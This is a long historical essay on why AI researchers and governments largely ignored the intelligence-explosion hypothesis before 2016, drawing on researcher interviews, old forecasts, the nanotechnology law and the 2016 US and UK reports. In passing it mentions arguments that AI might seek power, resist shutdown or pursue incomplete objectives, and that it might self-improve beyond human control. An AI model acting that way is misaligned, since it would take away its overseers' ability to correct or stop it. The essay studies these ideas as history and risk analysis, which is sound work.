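Solomonoff based his case on his equations and the record of falling hardware prices, while Schmidhuber, who directed an AI laboratory in Switzerland, based his on a design for a program called the Gödel machine. The program carries on with its ordinary task while it searches for a mathematical proof that some rewrite of its own code would better serve its goals. When it finds a proof, it makes the change, which may include rewriting the part that searches for proofs. In his commentary, Schmidhuber said that people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research was nearly there. Chalmers advised caution about researchers who advocate their own frameworks, and noted how far the practice lagged behind the theory. The design shows that a program could in principle rewrite all of itself without breaking its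 own rules, but proofs that a rewrite would be an improvement are extremely hard to find for any program complicated enough to be interesting.

Hutter endorsed the scenario and asked what an explosion would look like. He argued that if everything in a simulated world sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice nothing, and outsiders probably could not follow the whole process. Chalmers thought the inhabitants would always have some slower process to compare themselves with. Hutter also doubted that thinking faster can be sharply distinguished from thinking better, which is a problem for critics who accept that machines will be fast but deny that they will be superintelligent.

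Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by discussing what such machines might do. He argued that if their effects would be profound, even a small chance of building them in the foreseeable future made it prudent to prepare. He did not claim to have shown that an intelligence explosion was likely. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind to build general AI.

Thorstad lists Stuart Russell with Good and Solomonoff among the eminent defenders of the singularity hypothesis. Russell took the hypothesis seriously, but his main argument, in *Human Compatible* (2019), rests on much weaker assumptions. He argues that AI researchers usually build machines to pursue the objectives people give them, and that people seldom manage to state everything they care about. A more capable machine can do more damage pursuing an incomplete objective. His argument holds whether machines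 pass the human level in a week or over fifty years, so Russell could accept most of what Walsh and Thorstad say about returns and still be worried.

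## Why did most AI researchers not work on the question?

Moravec, Solomonoff, Schmidhuber, Hutter and Legg were among the few AI researchers who wrote at any length about an intelligence explosion before 2012. Most of their colleagues published nothing about it, which could mean that they had never met the idea, had rejected it or were keeping quiet. The useful evidence is what researchers said when asked about it or when they looked back on their careers.

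### Not knowing, rejecting and keeping quiet

Researchers' ignorance of the scenario is hard to document, because people don't write papers about ideas they haven't heard of. The clearest first-person account, Rahtz's *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (2017), comes from after the early period. Rahtz recalled that when he became interested in AI in 2015, he was excited and had no idea that the field would make him uneasy. He gradually picked up the worries from "economists, philosophers, and the mass media", and does not mention hearing them from other AI researchers. It must have been even easier for a newcomer to be unaware of them in 1985.

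The general idea of machines taking over was familiar early on, though. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1963 article by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon wrote that people "often discussed" what to do if machines became smarter than us and started to take over. He thought this bridge was a long way in the future, "if we ever have to cross it at all". His readers had therefore met the worry, but not necessarily Good's reason for it, which is that machines would design their own successors.

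Arthur Samuel, who wrote one of the first programs that learned from experience, knew of the worry and rejected it. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) repeated an argument he had made about twenty years before. He wrote that people might one day program machines to outperform them in most forms of mental activity, but that to do so "man himself must be smarter than the machine". He called this the proper answer to those who feared that machines would dominate us. It is a weak reply to Good, because it assumes that the designer is always a person. It is doubtful even when the designer is a person, since Samuel's own program had learned to play checkers better than he did.

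The best evidence about researchers who thought the scenario plausible and kept quiet comes from Alexander Kruel, who began his *Interview series on risks from AI* in 2011 by emailing questions to academics. *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* includes replies from four of them. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, said he had had such questions "for a long time" and was surprised that people were not more concerned. But he was not worried himself, because the problems with AI seemed so difficult.

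Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had helped to build the early robot Shakey, gave a 90% chance that a machine able to do most human jobs would improve itself to a massively superhuman level within five years, and a 50% chance that it would take only days. Yet he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in this century at 0.01%. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, called the chance of rapid self-improvement "good" and the risk of extinction "low". Both men seem to have considered an explosion likely but not very dangerous, which is a coherent reason to work on something else. Nilsson did want small-scale work on safe AI to begin at once. He also warned that his answers might be hasty.

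The fourth respondent, Peter Bentley of University College London, said that rapid self-improvement "won't happen", called the question silly, and wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Minsky was the first person Kruel wrote to, and he did not reply.

Four people are too few to be a representative sample, but their answers show why no single explanation is likely to cover everyone. There are at least seven possible explanations, and each leads to a prediction that can be checked against the documents.

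| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Failed forecasts had embarrassed the field | Open discussion before the failures and silence afterwards |
| The event seemed too far off | Researchers who expected it soonest study it most |
| There was nothing to define, test or prove | The exceptions are people who had a formal theory |
| Research had split into narrow tasks | The exceptions are people who still aimed at general intelligence |
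| The idea belonged to science fiction and outsiders | Academics in other fields avoid it too |
| Talk of danger could cost money | Researchers with no grants to lose speak more freely |
| Researchers had considered the idea and thought it wrong | They have specific objections, and give low odds when asked |

### The early forecasts

The founders of AI made confident forecasts with dates. Simon, Minsky and John McCarthy, who ran the Dartmouth workshop, all expected AI to achieve a great deal within a few decades. Muehlhauser collected the forecasts below, except for one that Samuel quoted against himself.

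| Who and when | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | Minsky died in 2016 |
| McCarthy, 1963, as Moravec described it in 1988 | A fully intelligent machine within a decade | 1973 |
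| Samuel, 1963 | Computers will learn from experience and converse freely | 1984 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | The 1990s |

Some of these predictions were less wild than they sound. Simon's sentence about "any work" comes from a passage on economics, in which he expected people to keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. McCarthy's ten-year prediction comes from a later account by Moravec. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

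The most extreme forecast of the period was attributed to Minsky, one of the founders of AI, but he probably never made it. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in the mass-market magazine *Life* that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that, which amounts to an intelligence explosion. Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and credited the robot Shakey with abilities it never had, and AI researchers complained of outright lies. The episode must have made them warier of talking to reporters about machines that educate themselves.

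Not all researchers were optimistic. When Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, 27% expected machines to reach the adult human level within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer.

Forecasts of this kind then nearly stopped. The collection that Muehlhauser used contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, all based on extrapolating from computer hardware. The collection is incomplete, since it omits Solomonoff's 1985 paper, but a few more predictions would not fill a two-decade gap. Muehlhauser concludes that experts stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility partly because they had learned from their earlier mistakes.

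Samuel said in his talk that he had been "completely wrong" to think that machine learning and conversation would be solved in twenty years, and that his AI predictions were nearly as far from coming true as when he made them. He then offered detailed forecasts for the year 2000, including pocket computers linked by radio to a larger machine at home. But he was "much less sure" about AI research, and suggested leaving the question as an exercise for his listeners.

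Other researchers saw caution as a professional duty. Drew McDermott had written in 1976 that AI was always "on the border of respectability", and therefore on the border of crackpottery. In 1984 he chaired the panel at which AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter". Companies were then rushing to buy expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. McDermott feared that high expectations would end in disaster, and urged colleagues to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". A bust did follow, and *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) compares the episode to the dot-com boom and bust, which also involved unrealistic expectations. Researchers who talked about ultraintelligent machines in those years were raising expectations, which senior people had asked the field to stop doing.

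The 2019 blog post *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* goes further and claims that by the 1990s researchers avoided mentioning human-level AI, for fear that others would call them "wild-eyed dreamers". The account is secondhand, and Samuel and McDermott are much better sources.

There is good evidence that embarrassment reduced talk of human-level AI. This can explain why researchers continued to neglect the question of what would follow human-level AI, but not why they neglected it to begin with. From 1957 to about 1970, the founders of the field had nothing to be embarrassed about, and they expected machines to match people within their own careers. If embarrassment were the main cause, they should have studied the question in those years. But Minsky gave it only a few sentences, and Simon and McCarthy are not known to have given it even that.

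### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known statement that the whole matter is too remote. He had taught AI at Stanford and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He already knew of the idea, having sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09. He made the remark in an interview with the website Fusion, which Robohub's *The case against killer robots* reposted in February 2015. Splinter's article of the same title has the full text. Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in hundreds of years, and pollution there might then be killing them, but working on that now was not productive. AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that".

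This statement is about how Ng chose his research, and it is more modest than the version most people know. A year later he told a conference in San Francisco that "worrying" about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. A researcher can reasonably decline a problem because he has no idea how to start on it, but that does not mean nobody should worry about it. Whether people should worry depends on when the danger might arrive and how much notice they would get.

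The comparison also assumes plenty of warning. Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, but an intelligence explosion would, by definition, leave little time once it had started. Ng was talking about machines turning evil, not designing other machines, so he may not have had this difference in mind. When the interviewer asked him about the next forty years, he gave no date but said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people.

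Ng, Shannon and Plaisted gave much the same reason over a span of about fifty years, that the prospect was distant, and no other explanation has such direct support. But distance alone does not explain why Simon and Minsky, who expected human-level machines soonest, did not study the consequences. About 59% of the people Michie polled expected machines at the adult human level within fifty years, which is within their students' lifetimes, and hardly any of them published on what would come next. Distance seems to have mattered mainly in combination with Ng's other reason, that he did not know what he would do if he worked on the question.

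### Nothing to measure

Samuel's account of the early field shows what researchers considered a good problem. He described the papers in *Computers and Thought*, the 1963 collection that became a standard text for early AI workers, as mostly about "toy" problems. The researchers had chosen problems that required new principles but were defined well enough to let them measure progress. Hayes-Roth (1997) later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that a field ought to "demonstrate incremental progress", a value he believed many of his colleagues and their patrons shared.

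An intelligence explosion met neither standard, because there was no agreed scale of intelligence, no machine to observe and no program to run. Even a working program could be hard to justify. Samuel recalled that IBM did not like its engineers wasting company time on checkers, so he did most of the work in his own time. He added the learning feature partly to make the program look respectable. He got time on the machines because the program was useful for testing new computers, and he often had them from eleven at night until seven in the morning. Given this, it is hard to imagine IBM paying for a study of what learning programs might eventually become.

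The researchers who did work on the question are roughly the ones this explanation predicts. Solomonoff had a pair of equations, Schmidhuber had a design based on mathematical proof, Legg and Hutter had a formula for intelligence, and Moravec had at least some arithmetic about eyes and processors. This explanation fits them better than any other does, although they may have built their theories because they already cared about general intelligence.

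The neglect also partly caused the lack of a formal problem. Solomonoff's model needs only simple calculus and a guess about hardware prices. Although experiments were out of reach in those decades, an economist or a computer scientist could have written the model down in 1965, and others could then have argued about the exponent, as they do now. Nobody did, so a student looking for a topic in 1975 would have found no literature to add to.

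### Narrow tasks with their own rewards

Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) describes how the field set out to match people's general problem-solving abilities but shifted to "performance programs", which are competent only in some special area. About fifty years after the field began, he retold the story as a mountaineering fable in *Routes to the Summit*. Some climbers give up on the summit when the climb gets hard and say that it is nobler to help people along the way. Many more leave later because their equipment has become so good. They "detoured into green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence.

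Success drew people away from the general goal as much as failure did. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, one expert system that helped a computer manufacturer configure its orders was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Narrow work also makes an intelligence explosion hard to picture. A vision program for driving has little in common with one for picking bolts out of a bin, and neither can help write its own successor. Only the programmers gain any general knowledge from the work. Someone who spent years on such systems could easily conclude that machines do not improve themselves. One reader of Kruel's interviews suggested that some respondents found his questions absurd because they took progress in AI to mean better versions of systems that had no room for self-improvement.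 That is a guess about their thinking, but Ng at least said in Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers* that almost all recent projects had AI do specialised tasks, and that general intelligence was what made people picture killer robots.

Rodney Brooks, unlike Nilsson, remembers human-level intelligence as the goal that "attracted most researchers into the field for the first sixty years" (Brooks 2018). Both can be right, because the goal that draws people into a field may have little to do with their daily work there. But Brooks's account limits how much specialisation can explain. Solomonoff, Hutter, Schmidhuber and Legg, who did take up the question, all aimed at general intelligence, as the specialisation explanation predicts. So did Minsky, McCarthy, Nilsson and Brooks himself, yet none of them studied what would happen after they succeeded. Aiming at general intelligence seems to have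 been almost a requirement for taking up the question, but it was far from enough.

### Science fiction and outsiders

Chalmers suggested that the "highly speculative flavour" of the singularity might be responsible for academic resistance to it. He offered no evidence for this conjecture, and he thought the resistance was a shame.

There is some indirect support for the explanation that the idea's reputation put researchers off, because philosophers left the subject alone too. Most of the other explanations apply only to AI researchers, since philosophers had made no failed forecasts about AI, had no programs to demonstrate and do not need experiments. Philosophers were also interested in thinking machines, and J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle all wrote well-known attacks on the idea that a computer could have a mind. Yet Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening essay to the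 commentaries on Chalmers, notes that philosophers had until recently taken less interest in the singularity than science fiction writers, who had used the idea since John Campbell's 1932 story *The Last Evolution*. The idea's reputation could have put off both groups, but both could also have ignored it because it seemed distant or because they had never read Good.

Chalmers had been interested in these ideas since he was a student and had heard the word "singularity" by 1997. He published his paper only in 2010, after the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit had invited him to speak, and he does not explain the delay.

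David Krueger, an AI researcher who worries about human extinction, blames his colleagues' attitude to outsiders. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) says researchers were too quick to call outsiders who raised concerns ignorant and their worries science fiction. The field had also dismissed Dreyfus, an outsider who argued in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that AI researchers were far too optimistic. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but judged it largely correct. He found that the AI community hardly responded to it, and often misrepresented Dreyfus when it did. Since the field dismissed an outsider who doubted its progress, it may have dismissed those who feared its success more because they were outsiders than because of what they claimed.

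The advocates sometimes hurt their own case. From the 1990s, forecasts of human-level AI came largely from one circle of futurists, who met on mailing lists such as the Extropians'. They made 18 of the 65 forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection, and the earliest AI scientists made only five, though people close to that circle did the collecting. Researchers who answered the advocates' questions could get a harsh response. Kruel passed on a remark about the comments on LessWrong, apparently from one of the academics he had interviewed: "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

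### Fear for funding

AI researchers worried about money, with good reason after the cuts to state funding in the 1970s, but the worries on record are about promising too much. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that the new boom would end in disappointment, as the last one had. A researcher who shared this fear had a reason not to mention ultraintelligent machines, even if he had no opinion about whether they were dangerous, because they would have sounded like the biggest promise of all.

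There is much less evidence that researchers hid a danger to protect their grants. One commenter on Kruel's interviews imagined that a researcher would want a journalist's readers to believe that the experts are not worried, and to look at "this cute dancing robot and give us more funding", but this is an outsider's guess about motives. No AI researcher from the early period seems to have admitted to keeping quiet for this reason. There is also no clear sign that researchers spoke more freely once they had no grants to lose. Nilsson, who had retired, took the scenario seriously, but so did Plaisted, who was still a professor and answered under his own name. Samuel, near the end of his life, was as dismissive of machine domination as he had been at IBM.

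### Disagreement and deference

Some researchers, including Bentley and Samuel, did not work on the question because they thought the scenario was wrong. Several of the sceptics in the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* issue also disputed more than the predicted dates. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, about a quarter of respondents called the argument for an intelligence explosion "quite unlikely" to be correct, and nearly as many called it "unlikely". Nobody can check whether opinion was similar in earlier decades, but if it was, disagreement with the scenario explains a good part of why researchers did not work on the question.

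This explanation cannot account for the other half of those respondents, who gave the argument roughly even odds or better. An event with even odds and enormous consequences would normally attract some research. The sceptics also published few objections before someone asked for them, although scientists seldom bother to refute ideas they consider silly.

Krueger describes another reason why researchers might neglect the question without having rejected the argument. Before 2012 he already knew the case for thinking that AI might seek power and resist shutdown, but he "figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical", and that his colleagues were often ignorant of the arguments. Plaisted had also noticed other people's lack of concern and wondered at it. David McAllester, whose subgroup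 wrote the AAAI panel's sceptical verdict, believed that machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he also complained on his blog that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success" in AI.

Social psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when many people privately hold a view but each assumes from the others' silence that hardly anyone shares it. Michie's poll, which found much more worry about machines taking over than the field's publications showed, fits this description. The evidence is still thin, because Krueger wrote as a campaigner and from memory, and three or four testimonies cannot show how common the experience was. But if it was common, the neglect could outlast its original cause, because each new researcher would assume that someone more senior had already looked into the question and found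 nothing.

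## Why did governments pay little attention to it?

Officials would have had to ask AI researchers whether an intelligence explosion was possible, and most AI researchers had not studied the question. Lack of contact with the field can't explain why governments paid the scenario little attention, because they funded much of the research. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, federal money and government laboratories were the main support for basic AI research in the United States for most of the field's history.

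### What governments wanted from AI

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published a paper on "man-computer symbiosis". Two years later he took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The paper, which Muehlhauser quotes, shows that military planners had already thought about machines that could think without people. A study group on the Air Force's future research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He was planning only for the years before machines could think alone, when people would set the goals and machines would do the routine work.

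Licklider's office became the main funder of American AI. In 1963 it gave MIT about $2 million for Project MAC, which was mostly meant to let many people use one large computer at once but also supported Minsky's AI group. Other parts of the government wanted something more specific: computers that could translate Russian scientific papers. By the mid-1960s they had spent about $20 million on this. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

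Basic research lost support next. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Pentagon to fund research with a military mission rather than basic science, and by about 1973 DARPA was spending less on AI. Also in 1969, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funding for neural network research, from which deep learning later grew, then fell to almost nothing.

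In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he argued that methods that worked on small puzzles would fail on real problems because the number of possibilities to search grows very rapidly. The government relied on the report when it ended support for AI in all but two universities. Its decision was about whether AI worked well enough to be worth funding. Michie's poll, which included a question about machines taking over, came out the same year but had no bearing on that decision.

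Historians disagree about how deep these cuts went. Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, dates a boom in AI from 1975 and says that the promise of useful applications kept total funding up, even though the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report had made basic research harder. If he is right, governments were moving their money to AI work that had a customer more than they were abandoning the field.

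The largest programmes came in the 1980s. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and eventually spent several hundred million dollars on it. The United States responded with an industrial research consortium, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. Its managers promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, who considered expert systems little more than clever programming, cut the AI work sharply. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s, well short of its original goals.

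The US government acted in the early 1980s because Japan had announced a plan, even though Japan had not yet built anything. So governments could take a speculative claim about intelligent machines seriously if a rival country was involved. No country had announced that it was trying to build a machine that would improve itself, so the intelligence explosion never reached officials as a rival's plan.

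### Superhuman AI in the nanotechnology debate

When American official documents mentioned superhuman AI in the 2000s, it was usually in discussions of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2002 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Commerce sponsored *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a long collection on combining nanotechnology with biology, computing and cognitive science. The collection was mainly about making people more capable.

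Congress came to the idea of dangerous machine intelligence through a magazine article. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. In 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on a bill to fund nanotechnology. The briefing paper for members, printed in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), summarised Joy's argument and added that many experts had dismissed it as better suited to science fiction. It also mentioned Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a thriller about swarms of intelligent microscopic robots, which had brought Joy's fears to a wider public.

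The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, had more immediate concerns. He opened the hearing by saying that the future of nanotechnology was hard to predict and that it was important to assess its risks to health and the environment, according to a short summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

Ray Kurzweil, one of the four witnesses, told the committee that by the 2020s computers would have more computing capacity than the human brain and scientists would be finishing reverse engineering the brain (Kurzweil, 2003, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*). In his spoken remarks he presented this as one of several benefits, along with cheap manufacturing and an end to most disease. He did not describe machines that design their successors. The dangers he discussed were engineered germs and, much later, self-replicating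 nanotechnology.

Kurzweil opposed giving up any of this research. He argued that a ban would require a totalitarian state and would only drive the work underground, and that defences would improve along with the threats, as antivirus software had limited computer viruses to a nuisance. He did want more study of the consequences, and proposed that nanotechnology programmes spend a share of their budgets on ethical, legal and social questions similar to the Human Genome Project's 3 to 5%. The bill would have authorised up to $350 million for the NSF's work in the field, so this share would have been about $10 million to $18 million. But he also said that existing regulation could handle near-term applications, and that the longer-term issues would deserve much more attention as the technologies came closer. Although he was the singularity's best-known advocate, his advice gave the committee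 no reason to start planning for an intelligence explosion.

Even so, Congress mentioned superhuman AI in a law thirteen years before the White House discussed the intelligence explosion. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 required the national nanotechnology programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other concerns in its research. The text in the U.S. Code (2018) lists among these concerns the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", so the clause was still there in 2018. The Act's authorised spending ran out after the 2008 fiscal year, but many of its provisions have no end date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains.

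The clause gave the job to people badly placed to do it. A National Academy of Sciences review, quoted in the House committee's briefing paper, had looked at how the NSF handled such questions in 2001. The foundation had invited proposals on the social implications of nanotechnology, received few and funded none. The call for proposals was written for physicists and engineers, and social scientists had to compete with them. For individual proposals, social implications were only one of six optional extras, and the review panels included no social scientists. The academy thought the NSF had acted in good faith but defeated its own purpose by the way it set up the competition. The foundation later tightened its rules for new research centres, but a question about superhuman AI would still have had to fit into a nanotechnology programme.

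Four years after the Act, *Nanotechnology* (2007), a study by Congress's Joint Economic Committee, confirmed how little had come of it. The study, issued under the name of the committee's senior Republican, Jim Saxton, took a government scientist's list of four generations of nanotechnology and added a possible fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". It described a period when intelligent machines would start making discoveries too complex for people, and science would accelerate under its own momentum. It treated this as one of the assumptions behind Kurzweil's forecast and did not examine whether it was true.

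The study also wrongly explained why a singularity might happen. The committee wrote that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where the growth rate becomes "almost infinite", but no exponential curve does this. Growth becomes infinite in a finite time only if each doubling takes less time than the last, and the study gave no reason to expect that. A reader who spotted the mistake could reasonably have dismissed the idea without seeing the better argument for it.

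Joy feared that a superior intelligence might not act solely in our interest. The committee replied that he was probably right about the direction of technology and wrong about its evil effects. It argued that the benefits of technology had vastly outweighed its dangers, that society had always found ways to manage even the worst of them, and that avoiding this danger would also mean giving up the benefits of greater automation. It expected society to notice any product that did serious harm and remove it fairly quickly. This is a sensible account of how governments deal with hazards like asbestos, though even that correction took decades. It is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion, which might be over before anyone had agreed on what was happening.

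The study also contains the plainest official admission of neglect from the early period. The committee wrote that, despite Joy's fears, there was "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" over possible long-term threats to humanity's existence. Policymakers were discussing whether tiny particles could damage people's health and how to involve the public. The committee did not see this as a failing. It wanted the government to go forward boldly and look for risks along the way.

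### Two reports on one day

On 12 October 2016, after several years of rapid progress in deep learning, the White House and a committee of the British Parliament each published a report on AI. The White House report included an explicit official assessment of the intelligence explosion.

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, had set up a subcommittee on AI that May, with members from twenty departments and agencies and seven White House offices. The White House's science office had also held five public workshops and received 161 replies to a request for information. The resulting report fairly summarizes Good's argument, which ends with machines that "quickly race far ahead of humans". In a note, the council said it was far from certain that such growth was likely or even possible, and suggested that machine intelligence might instead keep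 rising gradually after passing the human level. It concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy".

The council had two main reasons. The first was that it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The covering letter described human-level machines as very unlikely within twenty years. To warn against optimism, the council cited Simon's chess forecast, which took forty years to come true, and the early promises about machine translation. The failure of machine translation, which ALPAC had reported in 1966, was still influencing official opinion of AI fifty years later.

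Yet the same note gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only fourteen years off, to centuries away, so there was less of a consensus than the council claimed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, published two years earlier, the median respondent also thought it likely that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of matching them. The council left out this forecast and reported only the more comforting opinions about dates.

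The council's other reason was that the right policies for the near and medium term were, it argued, "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This argument has considerable merit, because a government that learns to test a driverless car properly acquires staff and methods that it would also need for a more powerful system.

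But some precautions are worth taking only if an intelligence explosion is possible. For instance, a government might track how much AI research machines were doing themselves, or agree with other governments on what to do if progress suddenly accelerated. Fixing today's privacy problems would not lead to either precaution, and neither would have cost much in 2016. The council came close to the first when it asked the subcommittee to watch for important milestones, and it wanted early warning of developments abroad. It also accepted that prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, so its position was much milder than dismissal.

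Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. He wrote that human brains are all roughly similar in intelligence, but artificial brains would vary as much as buildings and ships do. People who could afford a larger brain would become more intelligent, and so richer, and could then afford a larger one still. Ordinary people would not understand the language of the most intelligent minds and would lose their place in the most important policy discussions. This feedback loop depends on wealth, not on machines designing machines, so it could cause trouble even if returns to AI research were poor.

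The British report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of backbench MPs who do not speak for the government. The MPs noted a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all, but did not take sides. They quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". They then turned to other matters, including how to check that a learning system works as intended (under the heading "Safety and Control"), bias, privacy and who is liable when a driverless car crashes.

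The MPs also worried that Britain was falling behind. In 2015, suppliers shipped 75,000 robots in China and 2,400 in the United Kingdom. South Korea had invested about $100 million a year in robotics for around a decade, while Britain's main funder of engineering research had a robotics portfolio of £33.8 million. According to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the MPs' interim chair, Tania Mathias, reassured the public that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled anything in *Star Wars*. Still, the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, partly to advise on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. The commission could have considered the intelligence explosion if its members had wanted to.

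### Why the question found no home

Governments seldom record why they have not thought about something. The 2016 White House report is the exception, because it gives reasons for setting the scenario aside. For earlier decades, the reasons have to be inferred from how officials got their advice, who was responsible for what, and which issues did get their attention.

Officials mostly heard from people who doubted the scenario or thought it remote. In 2003 members of Congress read that many experts had dismissed Joy's fears, and in 2016 the White House cited an expert consensus that advanced AI was a long way off. Muehlhauser quotes John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, telling a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. An official who had consulted him then would have found little reason to act, because on his view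 AI first needed a new idea, which a government could not order.

By 2016 the advice had become more varied. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May lists the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose panel had reported its scepticism in 2009. It also lists the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which both took the danger from superintelligence seriously. In their chapter on ethics and law, the MPs quoted Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute on why nobody could fully explain a Go program's moves and on the privacy of medical records. Sceptical advice therefore cannot fully explain why governments paid little attention, at least at the end of the period, because the MPs also heard from an expert who took the danger seriously and used his evidence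 mostly for problems they already had.

A more persistent problem was deciding who was responsible. Geoff Mulgan, who ran the innovation charity Nesta, said of AI governance in Britain that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". Governments usually regulate technology through its products. The White House recommended doing the same with AI, and said that where existing rules covered a risk, officials should first ask whether those rules were adequate. Under this approach, driverless cars go to the transport department and drones to the aviation authorities, but a program that helps to write a better program inside a laboratory doesn't fall under any of these agencies. The one American law that mentioned superhuman AI assigned it to the nanotechnology programme, presumably because Congress was considering the nanotechnology bill when the subject came up.

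Changes of government disrupted even modest plans for AI. In March 2015 the British government promised to set up a council to lead its work on robotics and autonomous systems. It never did because, as someone who helped write the plan told MPs, "there was a change of Government and a slight change of direction". In 2014 a public body on employment and skills published a study of how automation might change work. The government did not have to reply to it, and two years later ministers announced that they were closing the body down. The White House published its own report less than four weeks before a presidential election, when the administration had a hundred days left in office. Governments that struggled to carry modest plans through an election were unlikely to plan for an event that their advisers placed decades away.

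Short political cycles do not always have this effect. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find nearly all the asteroids near the Earth that are more than 140 metres across, although a serious impact is very unlikely in any politician's career. NASA was the obvious agency to look for them, and astronomers could show Congress craters, photographs and calculated orbits. Neither was true of an intelligence explosion. The comparison suggests that a remote danger can get political attention if an agency is clearly responsible for it and experts can show evidence of it.

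The risks that officials did discuss had all produced some evidence, even if it was weak, but the intelligence explosion had produced none. Animal studies had linked certain nanoparticles to health problems, and by 2007 the nanotechnology programme claimed to be spending about $35 million a year on environmental, health and safety research. Driverless cars were already on the road. A civil servant briefing a minister on the intelligence explosion could have offered only Good's argument, some growth curves and the forecasts of people whose earlier forecasts had failed. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years was too wide for a treasury to budget for.

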